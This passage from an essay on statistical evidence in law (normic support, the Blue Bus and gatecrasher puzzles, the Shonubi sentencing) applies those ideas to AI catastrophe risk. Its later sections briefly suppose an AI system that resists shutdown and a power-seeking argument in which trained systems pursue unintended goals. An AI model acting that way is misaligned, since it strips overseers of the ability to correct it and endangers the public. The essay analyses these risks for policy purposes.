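The repair has an awkward consequence in the case of Jack, a habitual thief who was one of two customers in a shop on the day a watch disappeared. The other customer is known to be honest. Jack's record reveals a disposition to steal, so it could meet Silva's standard. Silva answers that his standard applies only to evidence that courts admit, and that many courts would not admit the record. On that answer, Jack's protection comes from the rules of admissibility rather than from the standard itself.

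Smith may also have had little need for the repair. Silva and Blome-Tillmann treat normic support plus a high enough probability as sufficient for a verdict, while Smith claims only that normic support is necessary. A court could agree that Luis's innocence would need explaining and still refuse to judge him by his family, for moral reasons that have little to do with the strength of the evidence.

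### Several statistics at once

A different problem arises when statistics accumulate. *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (Ross 2020) begins with a route on which the Blue Bus company runs 75% of the buses and a Red company runs the rest. One of the buses causes an accident, and investigators find that its tyre marks match a brand fitted to 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's. The police also find a hubcap of a kind that 96% of Blue's buses have and 2% of Red's. There is no known correlation between the tyres and the hubcaps.

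By Bayes' rule, if the tyres and hubcaps are independent within each company, the odds that the bus was Blue are

(75/25) × (90/5) × (96/2) = 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592 to 1.

Ross finds it hard to accept that the injured person should still get nothing. If 2,592 to 1 is not enough, Ross can add more evidence of the same kind. But a few Red buses have those tyres and a few have that hubcap, so one Red bus could have both without any special explanation. Smith's standard therefore seems to block the claim however many such statistics the claimant collects.

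A defender of Smith might say that several coincidences together need explaining even if each one alone does not. Ross answers with an observation by the philosopher John Hawthorne. People readily claim to know that they won't win the New York lottery thirty years in a row, but they would not claim to know that they will lose a single enormous lottery with the same odds. Since the chance of error is the same, it is hard to see why having thirty draws instead of one should allow people to know the outcome.

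Ross thinks rival theories have the same trouble. Under one, a court should compare how well each side's story predicts the evidence. The Blue company could then predict the evidence perfectly with a story about a Red bus that had exactly those tyres and that hubcap. Under another, statistical evidence is acceptable once the chance of error falls to around one in 10 million. That standard would admit many DNA matches, but not the tyres and the hubcap.

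He also argues that the evidence is insensitive, because it would have been the same if a Red bus had caused the accident. That seems doubtful, since only 5% of Red buses have the tyres that left the marks, and a Red bus would probably have left different ones. The marks also have a causal connection with the accident, which is what Thomson wanted. Ross's example is therefore a bigger problem for Smith than for Thomson or for Enoch and his co-authors.

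Ross suspects that the extra statistics persuade people because they make a good story. People can easily picture a Blue bus skidding and its hubcap rolling into the bushes, but imagining the coincidences that would clear the company takes effort. Perhaps people should therefore distrust their reaction and reject the combined statistics as well. The same concern applies to eyewitnesses, who also supply a vivid story. If vividness makes people trust the tyre and hubcap evidence too much, it may also make them trust witnesses too much, and the same bias would underlie the original puzzle.

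### Normic risk

Ebert, Smith and Durbach extend the idea from verdicts to risk. On the usual view, the size of a risk depends on how probable the bad outcome is. On the normic view, it depends on how normal the outcome would be, so the risk is high if the outcome could occur without anything abnormal happening. In the notation above, the lower n(outcome) is, given the evidence, the higher the risk.

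Duncan Pritchard describes two cases in which an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area. The first bomb will explode only if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery, a chance of one in 14 million. The second will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the Queen decides to speak a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the probability is again one in 14 million, but he thinks the first bomb is clearly riskier. The first bomb is also riskier on the normic account, because any six numbers can come up without special explanation, while the Queen speaking Polish would need one.

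When Ebert and colleagues put the cases to 105 people, more chose to face the second bomb than the first. But most judged the two risks equal, and only about a third thought the second bomb less risky. Some of these people may have doubted the stipulated odds. A bookmaker offered the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a football result much like the one in the story. If the three events were independent and each had those odds, the chance of an explosion would be one in 125 billion.

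A third bomb is a problem for the normic account. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, a chance of roughly one in a billion. That wouldn't need special explanation either, so the normic account rates this bomb exactly as risky as the first and riskier than the second. Ebert and his co-authors admit that this result is questionable. They suggest that people have two legitimate notions of risk, one based on probability and one on normality, and that neither is sufficient alone. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses the same distinction to examine people's right not to be put in danger by others. Hirvelä and Paterson object that the proposed replacements for the probabilistic theory also misclassify cases.

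The two notions also differ in how risks combine. Suppose you could be late for a meeting only if your car broke down or you met a traffic jam. If each risk is low, you would naturally conclude that the risk of being late is low. The normic account allows this inference. The most normal world in which you are late is one where the car breaks down or one where there is a jam, so the combined risk equals the larger of the two. Probabilities, however, can add up. The chance of rolling a five or a six is one in three, though each number has only a one in six chance. Some regulators ignore every hazard below a fixed level of risk. Ebert and his co-authors doubt that this is coherent if risk is just probability, because hazards that are each too small to consider can together exceed the level.

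### Ordinary mistakes

In *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, Fratantonio doubts that the normic account separates testimony from statistical evidence. She requires any theory of this kind to explain why testimony can be enough for a verdict when a market share is not, to fit the purposes of a trial, and to be usable by courts. She grants that courts could apply Smith's standard, but thinks it fails to explain why testimony can be enough.

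Suppose eyewitnesses are right 70% of the time. The other 30% of their testimony consists of lies, hallucinations and false memories, which are what Smith says would explain a mistake. So if an eyewitness turns out to be wrong, Fratantonio finds it unclear why anyone should need more than the known error rate to explain it. She adds the philosopher Marvin Backes's point that once your evidence includes an explanation of how a claim could be false, its falsity is no longer abnormal. Research has made the causes of mistaken testimony widely known, so perhaps courts should no longer consider such mistakes abnormal.

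Smith has a partial answer. An error rate predicts how many witnesses will be wrong, but it doesn't explain why this one was. Knowing that some people hallucinate is also different from learning that this witness does. But the same reasoning applies to buses. A market share predicts how often Red buses will be on a street, but each bus is there for some particular reason, perhaps a driver's shift or a diversion. Since every event has causes, Smith needs a principled way to say which events call for a *special* explanation, and the examples are more convincing than any rule he gives for extending them.

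Fratantonio concludes that a purely epistemic theory is unlikely to succeed, and that philosophers should look at what trials are for.

### What would need explaining about AI

None of these philosophers applies normic support to AI, but the concept reveals an ambiguity in the track-record argument. If someone has lost 100 lotteries in a row and Silva's mother has locked her car on each of the last 100 occasions, their records are equally long and uniform. Yet finding her car unlocked the next time would need a special explanation, while a win in the next lottery would not. The mother's record came from a habit she still has, whereas the lottery player lost only because winning was unlikely.

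The record of harmless inventions may or may not normically support the claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe. If societies reliably correct dangerous inventions in time, the record does support it, because a catastrophe would require an explanation of why the correction came too late or did not work. But if the inventions so far merely happened to be survivable, AI could be the exception without any special explanation, just as Joe could be the one customer who paid for his television. The record would then give no normic support, however long it was.

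We need evidence about how people dealt with dangerous inventions, not just a count of inventions, to tell which kind of record this is. Correction was slow in the DES cases, where companies sold the drug for thirty years, but society survived to learn from the mistake. An AI system that resisted shutdown would interfere with correction, and a catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it. Evidence that a system could interfere in this way would weaken the support the record provides, much as a witness's admission about hallucinations weakens her testimony. Silva's stricter version would also require that somebody or something have the function of correcting such dangers. A drug regulator has that function, but it is less clear that humanity as a whole does.

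Even a stable cause would not guarantee a low probability. Suppose correction could fail in twenty independent ways, each with a 5% chance. Every failure would need explaining, so the record could still provide normic support for safety. But the probability of at least one failure is 1 − .95^20, or about 64%. A policymaker who heard only that a catastrophe would be abnormal could badly underestimate its probability.

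The same test applies in reverse to the power-seeking argument, where the question is whether a harmless outcome would need explaining. As the argument stands, training *can* produce unintended goals. A harmless system would need no special explanation, because its training might not have produced any. The argument would provide normic support for a catastrophe only if each step would normally happen given the evidence. If researchers knew that a highly capable system had such goals and the means to pursue them, they would need an explanation if it remained harmless, perhaps that its developers caught it in time.

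If evidence normically supports each step of an argument, it also normically supports all the steps together, however many there are. But if there are five steps and each has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the probability of all five is only about 33%. Evidence can therefore normically support a conclusion that is probably false.

A defender of precautions can make the weaker claim that a catastrophe would not be abnormal. On the normic account, that makes the risk high whether or not the catastrophe is likely. The third bomb shows why this claim is not enough on its own, since a one-in-a-billion lottery result counts as a high risk in the same sense. A government deciding how much to spend on safety still needs some idea of the probability.

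People who accept the same facts about AI can also disagree about what is normal. Someone who sees AI as one more technology may think that technologies normally stay under human control, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain how control would fail. Someone who sees it as a new kind of capable agent may think that such agents normally gain power over less capable ones, so anyone who predicts safety must explain what would prevent this. Each can regard their own doubts as passive and expect the other to provide the explanation. Smith's definition doesn't settle this, because how much explanation an outcome needs depends on which causes are at work, and they disagree about those causes. The problem is smaller in court because most people agree on how witnesses normally behave.

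They could still make progress by looking for those causes. A disaster caused by an unintended goal would begin to need explaining if developers regularly found and removed such goals before releasing their systems. It would need much less explanation if they regularly found them only after release.

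## Explanations from what verdicts are for

Legal scholars were looking for the answer in the purposes of trials before Fratantonio did. Since the 1970s, they have defended refusing bare statistics by pointing to how verdicts affect the parties and everyone who hears of them. Most of these arguments would hold even if a market share were excellent evidence.

### Deterrence

Enoch and colleagues adapted their deterrence argument from legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's article on character evidence. Courts usually keep a defendant's bad character from the jury, although it can help to show who is guilty. Sanchirico's explanation is that a person's character is already set when he decides whether to commit a crime. If a court will hold it against him whether or not he commits the crime, less of his punishment depends on what he does next, and he has less reason to obey the law.

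The same is true of John, who is standing outside a stadium where 98% of the spectators have got in without paying. His own choice hardly changes that percentage, so if courts convict on it, he can expect a conviction whether or not he buys a ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and the fine is $500. He will pay $520 if he buys a ticket and $500 if he gatecrashes. If hardly anyone has gatecrashed, courts won't convict him on the percentage, and he still saves $20 by climbing the fence.

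The law's incentive to obey is

fine × (probability of conviction if he offends − probability of conviction if he obeys).

The difference in brackets is almost zero when the only evidence is the bare statistic. If the evidence comes from a guard who catches 90% of gatecrashers and wrongly accuses 10% of paying spectators, the difference is .8 and the incentive is worth $400.

Deterrence and sensitivity depend on the same fact. Before the event, John wants to know whether "if I pay, they will not punish me" is true. Afterwards, the same fact is expressed as "had he paid, they would not have punished him", and a conviction is sensitive only if that is true. Enoch and colleagues think sensitivity explains why people find statistics suspicious, while the incentive gives a court reason to share the suspicion.

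They admit several complications. John could go home and have an alibi, or keep proof that he paid. Because a person usually has a motive before deciding whether to act on it, the argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts readily accept. And some crimes will not happen unless this person commits them, which gives him a strong reason to hold back, because without a crime there will be no trial.

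The last complication is that, on deterrence alone, liability looks better than refusal in the Blue Bus case, which made the puzzle famous. Suppose Blue has 90% of the buses and courts make it pay for every accident in which nobody can identify the bus. Blue has the full incentive to drive carefully, because each accident its drivers avoid means one fewer claim to pay. Its rivals have no incentive, since Blue pays for their accidents too. But if courts refuse to rely on market share, nobody pays for these accidents, and no company has an incentive to prevent them.

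Enoch and colleagues leave open how incentives would affect a bus company, which must decide on precautions, drivers' hours and how many buses to run. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, think that Enoch and colleagues' discussion of incentives goes wrong in some important ways. They think incentives give a much better reason to base liability on statistics in lawsuits over toxic substances than in the Blue Bus case. That is plausible, because a manufacturer may know in advance that no victim will be able to trace an illness to its product.

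The gatecrasher version also applies to rules for AI developers. Suppose ten equal firms share a levy that rises with the number of safety incidents across the industry. One firm could spend $10 million on a precaution that would cut the levy by $50 million, but it would save only $5 million itself. If each firm paid for its own incidents, this one would save the whole $50 million. With three firms instead of ten, each would save about $17 million, so the precaution would be worth buying even under the shared levy. The problem is therefore smaller when an industry has few leading firms, though each still has too little reason to be careful.

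This argument favours evidence that depends on a firm's own conduct, such as tests of its systems, rather than mechanism evidence in general. A regulator who restricted every developer equally because theory predicts power-seeking would give a careful firm no more credit than a regulator who relied on the industry's record. The argument applies only to how a regulator treats individual firms. Using a base rate to decide whether the industry needs rules at all does not weaken anyone's incentives.

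### One company pays for everything

A verdict against Blue in a single case is 90% likely to be right. But a court that accepts market share as proof once will have to accept it again. Over 100 accidents with unidentified buses, Blue would pay for all 100, including the ten or so that its rivals caused, so every mistake would fall on Blue. It would pay about 11% more than the cost of the harm it did, and its rivals could undercut its fares because they would not have to pay for the accidents they caused.

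Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, also insists that rules of evidence work like policies, but he uses the point to argue against a rule that statistics are never enough. Under that rule, injured people would lose case after case. In the example, all 100 would go uncompensated, and the court would wrongly clear Blue 90 times. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer made a similar count for a rodeo, which *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* restates for a crowd of 1,000 with 900 gatecrashers. The court makes 100 mistakes if it finds against everyone and 900 if it finds against no one.

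Ross takes one real example from industrial disease. Labourers who had breathed asbestos dust under several employers developed mesothelioma, which is often fatal. According to a medical theory popular at the time, a single fibre could cause the disease, so one employer was presumably responsible, but nobody could tell which. The labourers' claims were bound to fail under the ordinary rules, but British courts made exceptions in a series of cases that began with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*. Ross thinks that leaving these workers with nothing because the only evidence about causation was statistical would have been a serious injustice.

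Repeated error is therefore a good objection to making the largest company pay in full, but it is a poor reason to make nobody pay. If Blue paid 90% of the damages in each of the 100 cases, its total bill would roughly match the harm it caused. *Sindell* applied the same approach to drug companies, which had to pay in proportion to their market share.

A policymaker who dismisses every warning about a new technology because such warnings seldom come true makes the same kind of systematic mistake. The policy will nearly always be right, but all its errors will be about technologies that really are dangerous. A bus company can recover from overpaying and a court can change its rule, but nobody could correct the policy after an extinction. Scaling the response to the probability helps here too, since a small chance of disaster can justify some spending on safety without justifying a ban.

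### Evidence nobody brought

A claimant who offers only a market share might have been able to find other evidence, since passengers might remember the accident and a damaged bus would need repairs. The legal scholar David Kaye, writing about the gatecrashers, suggested that a court may draw an inference when a claimant could have gathered evidence but did not. The relevant probability is then conditional on both the market share and the absence of that evidence.

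Bayes' rule shows how strong this inference has to be. A 90% share gives odds of nine to one that the bus was Blue. Suppose a claimant would come to court without further proof in only 5% of cases where the bus was Blue, because such proof could usually be found, and in 50% of cases where it belonged to someone else. The lack of further proof then has a likelihood ratio of one tenth, which lowers the odds to 0.9 to one, a probability of 47%, and the claim fails. But if the first figure were 20% instead of 5%, the probability would still be 78%. So the inference defeats the claim only when better evidence would have been easy to find.

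The inference from missing evidence can also count against the defendant. Blue knows where its buses were, just as Hertz could check business records that the Kaminskys did not have. It cannot explain everyone's reluctance either, because when Lord Leggatt told his audience to ignore the inference, about a third of those who answered still rejected the 80%.

This reason applies fairly well to AI, because it does not depend on anyone standing accused. If a developer defends a new system by pointing to the harmless record of earlier ones, but could easily have tested the new system and did not, a regulator can reasonably find the defence less convincing. The same goes for someone who predicts disaster from theory and ignores an experiment that could check one of the steps. A regulator can also order the test and wait for the result, which a court usually cannot do. But no test can show directly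 whether a catastrophe will happen, so nobody should infer anything from the absence of such direct evidence.

### Verdicts the public can accept

Charles Nesson, a law professor at Harvard, argued in 1985 that accuracy is only one of the aims of a trial. In a passage that *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* quotes, he wrote that the judicial system tries to "project an acceptable account about what happened". People can take a verdict as a report of an event when they hear that a witness saw a Blue bus hit the victim, but they will take it as a bet if the only evidence is the bus company's market share. Nesson accepted that refusing such evidence makes verdicts less accurate, but thought the loss of accuracy could be justified.

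A critic can reply that a verdict based on a witness is also a bet, with less obvious odds. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers five moral claims against statistical verdicts, including that they gamble with a defendant's liberty or property and that they fail to treat defendants as unique individuals. He rejects all five, arguing that they amount to a wish to make the risk of error less visible, which he calls "squeamishness rather than coherent morality".

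The experiments on mock jurors give Nesson some support against this. Wells told his participants that the official's method was right only 80% of the time, so the risk of error was as plain as in the statistical version, but they still accepted the official's conclusion far more readily. Public acceptance seems to depend on the kind of evidence as well as on how visible the risk is. But the experiments don't show what people ought to accept. A court that always followed public acceptance would have to convict on an unreliable kind of evidence if the public accepted it.

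Nesson's reason applies to AI policy only in a weaker form. A government that delays a system's release does not announce that the system did something, or even that it would have. It still has to give the public its reasons, but "the risk was too high" can be an honest reason for a precaution, though it would be an odd reason for a murder verdict.

### Sharing out the mistakes

Two kinds of evidence can lead to the same number of wrongful convictions but distribute them very differently. Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil object to some statistical evidence because of how it distributes these errors. As Ross summarises their argument, relying on demographic statistics can expose members of certain groups to an unfairly high risk of mistaken conviction.

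An invented example shows the unfairness. One thousand people attend each of two concerts. At the first, 980 gatecrash and 20 pay, and at the second, 20 gatecrash and 980 pay. A court that relies only on these numbers convicts everybody at the first concert and nobody at the second, so it convicts 20 innocent people and acquits 20 guilty ones. If the court relies instead on a guard who classifies 98% of people correctly, whether or not they paid, it makes just as many errors of each kind, because the guard wrongly accuses 2% of the 1,000 people who paid and misses 2% of the 1,000 who did not. But with the guard, every innocent person runs the same 2% risk of conviction, whereas with the numbers alone, the risk is 100% for those who paid at the first concert and zero for those who paid at the second.

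Equal treatment leads to more wrongful convictions, though. Half of the people whom the guard accuses at the second concert are innocent, because so few people there gatecrashed. Suppose a court combined the guard's word with the share of gatecrashers at each concert, and convicted only when the probability of guilt was above 95%. It would convict people whom the guard accused at the first concert and nobody at the second. On average, it would convict fewer than one innocent person, instead of 20. Only the first crowd would still face that small risk, but it would be no greater for them than with the guard alone. The people with the most to complain about therefore seem better off, or at least no worse off, when the court uses the statistic as well as the guard. Fairness is a much stronger objection to using statistics alone than to using them alongside other evidence.

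Something similar could happen to AI developers. If a regulator refused licences to all small companies because small companies had a bad safety record, the careful ones would be penalised for the failures of others. If the regulator instead used the record to decide whom to inspect first, it would treat careful companies less harshly and would probably learn more.

### Yes or no

A shopkeeper who thinks Joe probably stole his television can respond in proportion to his confidence, perhaps by watching Joe when he comes in. A court cannot do this because it has no verdict of "probably guilty".

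Ross comes closer to saying that courts should be less cautious than individuals, even though a verdict discards whatever doubt remains. Someone who refuses to say that a lottery ticket has lost can still believe that it very probably has, and loses nothing by refusing, but a court that refuses to say whose bus it was has decided the case in the company's favour. The rules for outright belief are therefore a poor guide to verdicts. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, reads Ross as holding that scholars should be less averse to statistics partly because courts cannot hedge.

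Governments can usually respond to AI by degrees, so they are rarely in the court's position. But some choices are close to all-or-nothing. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can run the model, and the company cannot take the weights back. If a government lets the release go ahead while it postpones judging the risks, it has already made the decision.

### Comparing rival stories

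All these reasons treat the refusal as an exception to the rule that a claimant with a probability above 50% should win. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that this was never the right rule. He thinks a civil court should compare the claimant's story with the defendant's and ask which is more probable on the evidence:

P(claimant's story | evidence) / P(defendant's story | evidence) > 1.

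By Bayes' rule, the ratio of two stories' probabilities given the evidence is the likelihood ratio of the evidence multiplied by the prior odds. In the Blue Bus case, one story is that a Blue bus hit the victim, and the other is that a Red bus did. On Ross's account of Cheng's treatment, the market share is equally compatible with both. Blue would have had 90% of the buses that day whichever bus was involved, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the court starts by treating the stories as equally probable, they remain so, and the claimant, who has the burden of proof, loses. A witness who identified the bus as Blue and is right 80% of the time would give a likelihood ratio of 4, as in the cab problem, and the claimant would win.

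This result depends on the court starting from even odds. If the court instead uses the market share to set the prior odds, as a statistician would, the ratio is nine to one and Blue loses. A court has some reason to begin by treating the parties as equals, but doing so will lead to strange decisions when the base rate and the witness disagree. In the cab problem, a court that started from even odds would reach the answer that Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave by mistake. It would find against the Blue company, even though 17 of every 29 reports of a Blue cab are wrong.

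Cheng's ratio does better with another old puzzle. A claimant usually has to prove several things, for instance that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused the harm. Suppose each is 60% probable and they are independent. Each passes the threshold, but the probability of both is only 36%. On a comparative approach, the claimant can still win, because no single rival story is as probable as hers. "Negligent, but did not cause it" and "caused it, but was not negligent" have a probability of 24% each, and "neither" has 16%.

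That would be a bad way to forecast a catastrophe, though it may be a sensible way to settle a dispute between two parties. The five-step version of the power-seeking argument, with each step 80% probable, gave a catastrophe a probability of about 33%. The argument is most likely to fail at the first step, with a probability of 20%, followed by the second, with 16%. Catastrophe would therefore be more probable than any single way of avoiding it, even though the total probability of avoiding it is twice as high. A 33% chance of catastrophe would be alarming enough, but a policymaker should add up the probabilities of all the ways of avoiding it instead of asking which single story is most probable.

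Other scholars have taken similar approaches to Cheng's. Sullivan (2019) bases every burden of proof on likelihoods and connects this with research that describes fact-finding as a comparison of stories. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* also favours comparing stories, but by their plausibility, and criticises Cheng for wanting fact-finders to use numbers instead of words.

### The defence of probability thresholds

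Krauss would accept a verdict against the Blue Bus company, contrary to Sullivan's claim, which he quotes, that "no one seriously thinks it is the right outcome". He argues that statistical evidence should be enough for a civil judgment or even a criminal conviction. He starts from the presumption that all relevant evidence should receive its due, and thinks the people affected by trials would care mainly about accuracy. In England, Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the use of subjective probability in judicial fact-finding and think it can clear up the Blue Bus paradox. Mostyn is the judge whose oxygen tap example showed the danger of rounding a probability up to a certainty.

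Fratantonio traces the disagreement to a difference in method. Legal probabilists begin with a value, accuracy, and work out which rules would promote it. Most of their opponents begin with the judgment that Blue should not pay and look for a value that would explain it. They will find one even if the judgment is mistaken.

Tribe complains that jurors who apply formulas will come to see their task as mechanical and forget its human side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two probabilist philosophers, Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, for the reply that thresholds need not be mechanical, because they can vary with the stakes of each case. Another complaint is that it seems absurd to convict at a probability of .95 and acquit at .94. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* answers that almost any standard has a sharp cut-off somewhere. A small difference in the evidence can also turn an unreasonable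 doubt into a reasonable one, and stating the standard as a number only makes the cut-off visible.

Probabilists can also show that numbers are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model of the case of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering her two baby sons. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built it as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability attached to each link. The model starts with a probability of guilt of about 8%. Bruising on both boys and the lack of any sign of disease raise it to 70%, which would not be enough for a conviction. Evidence that emerged only at the appeal, showing that the elder boy did have a disease, lowers it to less than half a percent. Anyone who disagrees can change an input and see how much the probability of guilt changes.

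Nearly everybody on both sides of the debate assumes that refusing good statistics makes verdicts somewhat less accurate. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* disputes this with the example of a magic die. The number on the die, from 1 to 10, gives the defendant's probability of guilt in tenths, and the court convicts only above 80%, which means on a 9 or a 10. Those convictions will be right 95% of the time on average. How far accuracy exceeds the threshold depends on how the probabilities are spread out. If witnesses vary widely in reliability, many of those who pass an 80% test will be much more reliable than that. If the proportion of gatecrashers at most events is only just above 80%, convictions based on the proportion will be right only a little more than 80% of the time. A court that can punish only a fixed number of people would then make fewer mistakes by relying on witnesses.

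The argument works only if courts know how reliable each witness is. The paper describes a hypothetical test of witnesses on large numbers of photographs, which courts do not run. It also gives no reason to prefer a witness known to be right exactly 90% of the time over a statistic of exactly 90%.

As Ross points out, a legal system could keep probability thresholds and add a separate rule that statistics alone are insufficient. The rule would need its own justification, which deterrence or fairness might supply in some kinds of case but not in others. This position seems the most reasonable because it lets a court treat a gatecrasher differently from an asbestos company without denying that the statistics are evidence in both cases.

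### Who would be wronged?

Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, thinks the deterrence argument misses the main point. People object to convicting John because it would wrong him, not because it would weaken other people's incentives. Adams explains the wrong through an analogy with friendship. A real friend is disposed to help you even when it is inconvenient. Similarly, anyone who puts another person's important interests at risk must be disposed to guard against wrongfully harming that person, in a range of possible circumstances and not only in the actual one. A state that convicts on bare statistics lacks this disposition, because it would have convicted John even if he had paid.

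Adams observes that in court, people use evidence *against* someone. The harm has already happened, and the statistic is used to identify who was responsible. People use base rates differently in arguments about AI. The catastrophe has not occurred, so there is no culprit to identify, and a low base rate of disasters is not evidence against anyone.

The closest counterpart to a defendant here is an AI developer. A developer that loses its licence because of what other companies did has a complaint much like the Blue Bus company's. No developer would have that complaint about a rule requiring all developers of powerful systems to test them, since the rule imposes a cost without attributing wrongdoing. Even a company singled out unfairly would lose money rather than its liberty, and Ross notes that philosophers disagree about whether moral blame plays any role in civil judgments.

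The public also has interests at stake, and in this respect it is more like the pedestrian than the bus company. If Adams is right that people who impose risks on others must guard against harming them, developers and governments owe that protection to everyone an AI system could kill. The principle he uses to explain why a court should hold back would then give a government a reason to act.

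## Reference classes in court and for AI catastrophe

Anyone who uses a base rate has to choose a class of cases to count. Every case belongs to many classes, and the rate usually differs between them. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, repeats an old example about Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has counted the Texan philosophers. The probability that Jones is a millionaire is then 99% if we go by Texans and 1% if we go by philosophers.

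Lawyers can exploit the choice of reference class. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. Like the families in the Bendectin case, she tries to show that exposure at least doubled her risk, so she needs an estimate of her risk without it. She would like to base the estimate on women under fifty with no family history of cancer, because their risk is low. The company responsible would rather use smokers, if she smokes. Suppose her risk after the spill was 3 in 1,000. If the background risk is 1 in 1,000, the relative risk is 3 and she may win, but if it is 2 in 1,000, the relative risk is only 1.5 and she probably loses. The jury could try to use everything it knows about her, but she is the only person who fits the full description, and one person is too few to estimate a risk from.

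The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other definitions of probability as well as the frequency definition. If a probability is a physical tendency, somebody has to say which features of a driver determine the tendency to crash. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, somebody has to say which evidence. People who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief can avoid the question by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then it is unclear why those beliefs should guide anyone. Hájek's own view is that conditional probabilities are basic. Jones has one probability of being a millionaire given that he is a Texan and another given that he is a philosopher, and he need not have an unconditional one as well. That may be correct, but somebody deciding whether to lend Jones money still has to know which conditional probability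 to use.

The same difficulty arises when computers score people for risk. A score is calibrated within a group if, for example, about 30% of the members who score 30% have the predicted outcome. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that calibration within groups does not guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) discusses the related concern that different models will make conflicting predictions about the same person and decisions about large numbers of people will become arbitrary.

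### A smuggler's earlier trips

In December 1991, customs officers at JFK airport stopped Charles Shonubi on his way back from Nigeria. While they held him, he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. Shonubi earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but he had apparently made eight trips to Nigeria in 15 months, each costing at least $900. A jury convicted him of smuggling heroin on the last trip.

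Federal sentencing rules allowed the judge, Jack Weinstein, to punish Shonubi for the earlier trips as well, and the sentence depended on the total weight of heroin. The 427.4 grams alone would have meant 78 to 97 months in prison. Weinstein multiplied that weight by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, which raised the range to 151 to 188 months, and he imposed 151. On appeal, Judge Cardamone accepted that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on all eight trips (*United States of America v. Charles O. Shonubi*, 1993). But nobody had proved that he carried the same amount each time, and Cardamone called the total "surmise and conjecture". The court required "specific evidence" of the amount, such as drug records, admissions or testimony.

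Weinstein tried again with better statistics. He obtained records of 117 other Nigerian couriers who had swallowed heroin and been caught at JFK during the period of Shonubi's trips. They had carried 432 grams on average. The government's expert used a computer to pick seven of them at random and add up their loads, 100,000 times. He concluded that there was a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on his first seven trips, or more than 3,140 grams including the eighth.

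A panel of experts appointed by Weinstein used the same records and got much lower totals. One of them filled 103 balloons with powdered sugar, thought about swallowing them, and concluded that couriers learn to carry more with practice. The panel therefore assumed that Shonubi started with the smallest load in the records and worked up to 427.4 grams. Depending on how fast he learned, the total for all eight trips was 1,930 or 1,479 grams. So even when the experts agreed on the reference class, their estimates depended on their beliefs about how couriers behave.

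Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. The appeals court had also told him to add a penalty for perjury, so the sentence was again 151 months. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Chief Judge Newman (1997) rejected the sentence. He allowed that the records "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but they covered 117 other people, and the court wanted evidence of what Shonubi himself had done. The court did not give the government a third chance. Weinstein then reduced the sentence, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

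The court did accept one extrapolation. A chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons and scaled up to get 427.4 grams. Shonubi had not objected, and the balloons were his own. Michael Finkelstein, a statistician working for the defence, pointed out that the chemist had also chosen the four balloons at random, whereas the 117 couriers were in the sample because they had been caught. If heavier loads are easier to detect, couriers who got through carried less on average than those who were caught, and Shonubi had got through seven times.

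Newman's objection would apply however accurate the estimate was. In 2001, the philosopher Mark Colyvan, with Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, argued that the estimate itself was doubtful, because Shonubi belonged to many classes and the choice among them was open to question. Franklin asks why the court should compare him with Nigerian couriers at JFK rather than toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. Toll collectors presumably import almost no heroin, so that class would have given an estimate near zero. Nobody would take that estimate seriously, because people already know from their understanding of smuggling, not from the records of the 117 couriers, that a courier's day job has little to do with how much he can swallow.

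### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

Cheng wanted a way to choose a reference class that relied less on intuition. His proposal, made four years before he argued for comparing the two parties' stories, also relies on comparison. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line through the data may be too simple and miss a real pattern. A very wavy curve can pass close to every point, but it will fit accidents of the sample and make worse predictions about new students. Cheng argues that an overly broad class is like the straight line and an overly narrow one is like the wavy curve, so courts could borrow the criteria that statisticians use to choose between models.

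According to Franklin, Cheng recommends Akaike's Information Criterion or something similar. Its formula is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. A lower score is better, so each additional quantity has to improve the fit enough to make up for a penalty of 2.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 women in a town have had the cancer, and that half of the 1,000 smoke. If 15 of the 20 are smokers, using separate rates for smokers and non-smokers improves the fit by 5.3 points. That is more than the penalty, so the court should use the narrower class. Now suppose that half of the women own blue handbags, including 11 of the 20 who have had the cancer. Using separate rates for owners and non-owners improves the fit by only 0.2 points, which is less than the penalty, so the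 court should ignore handbags.

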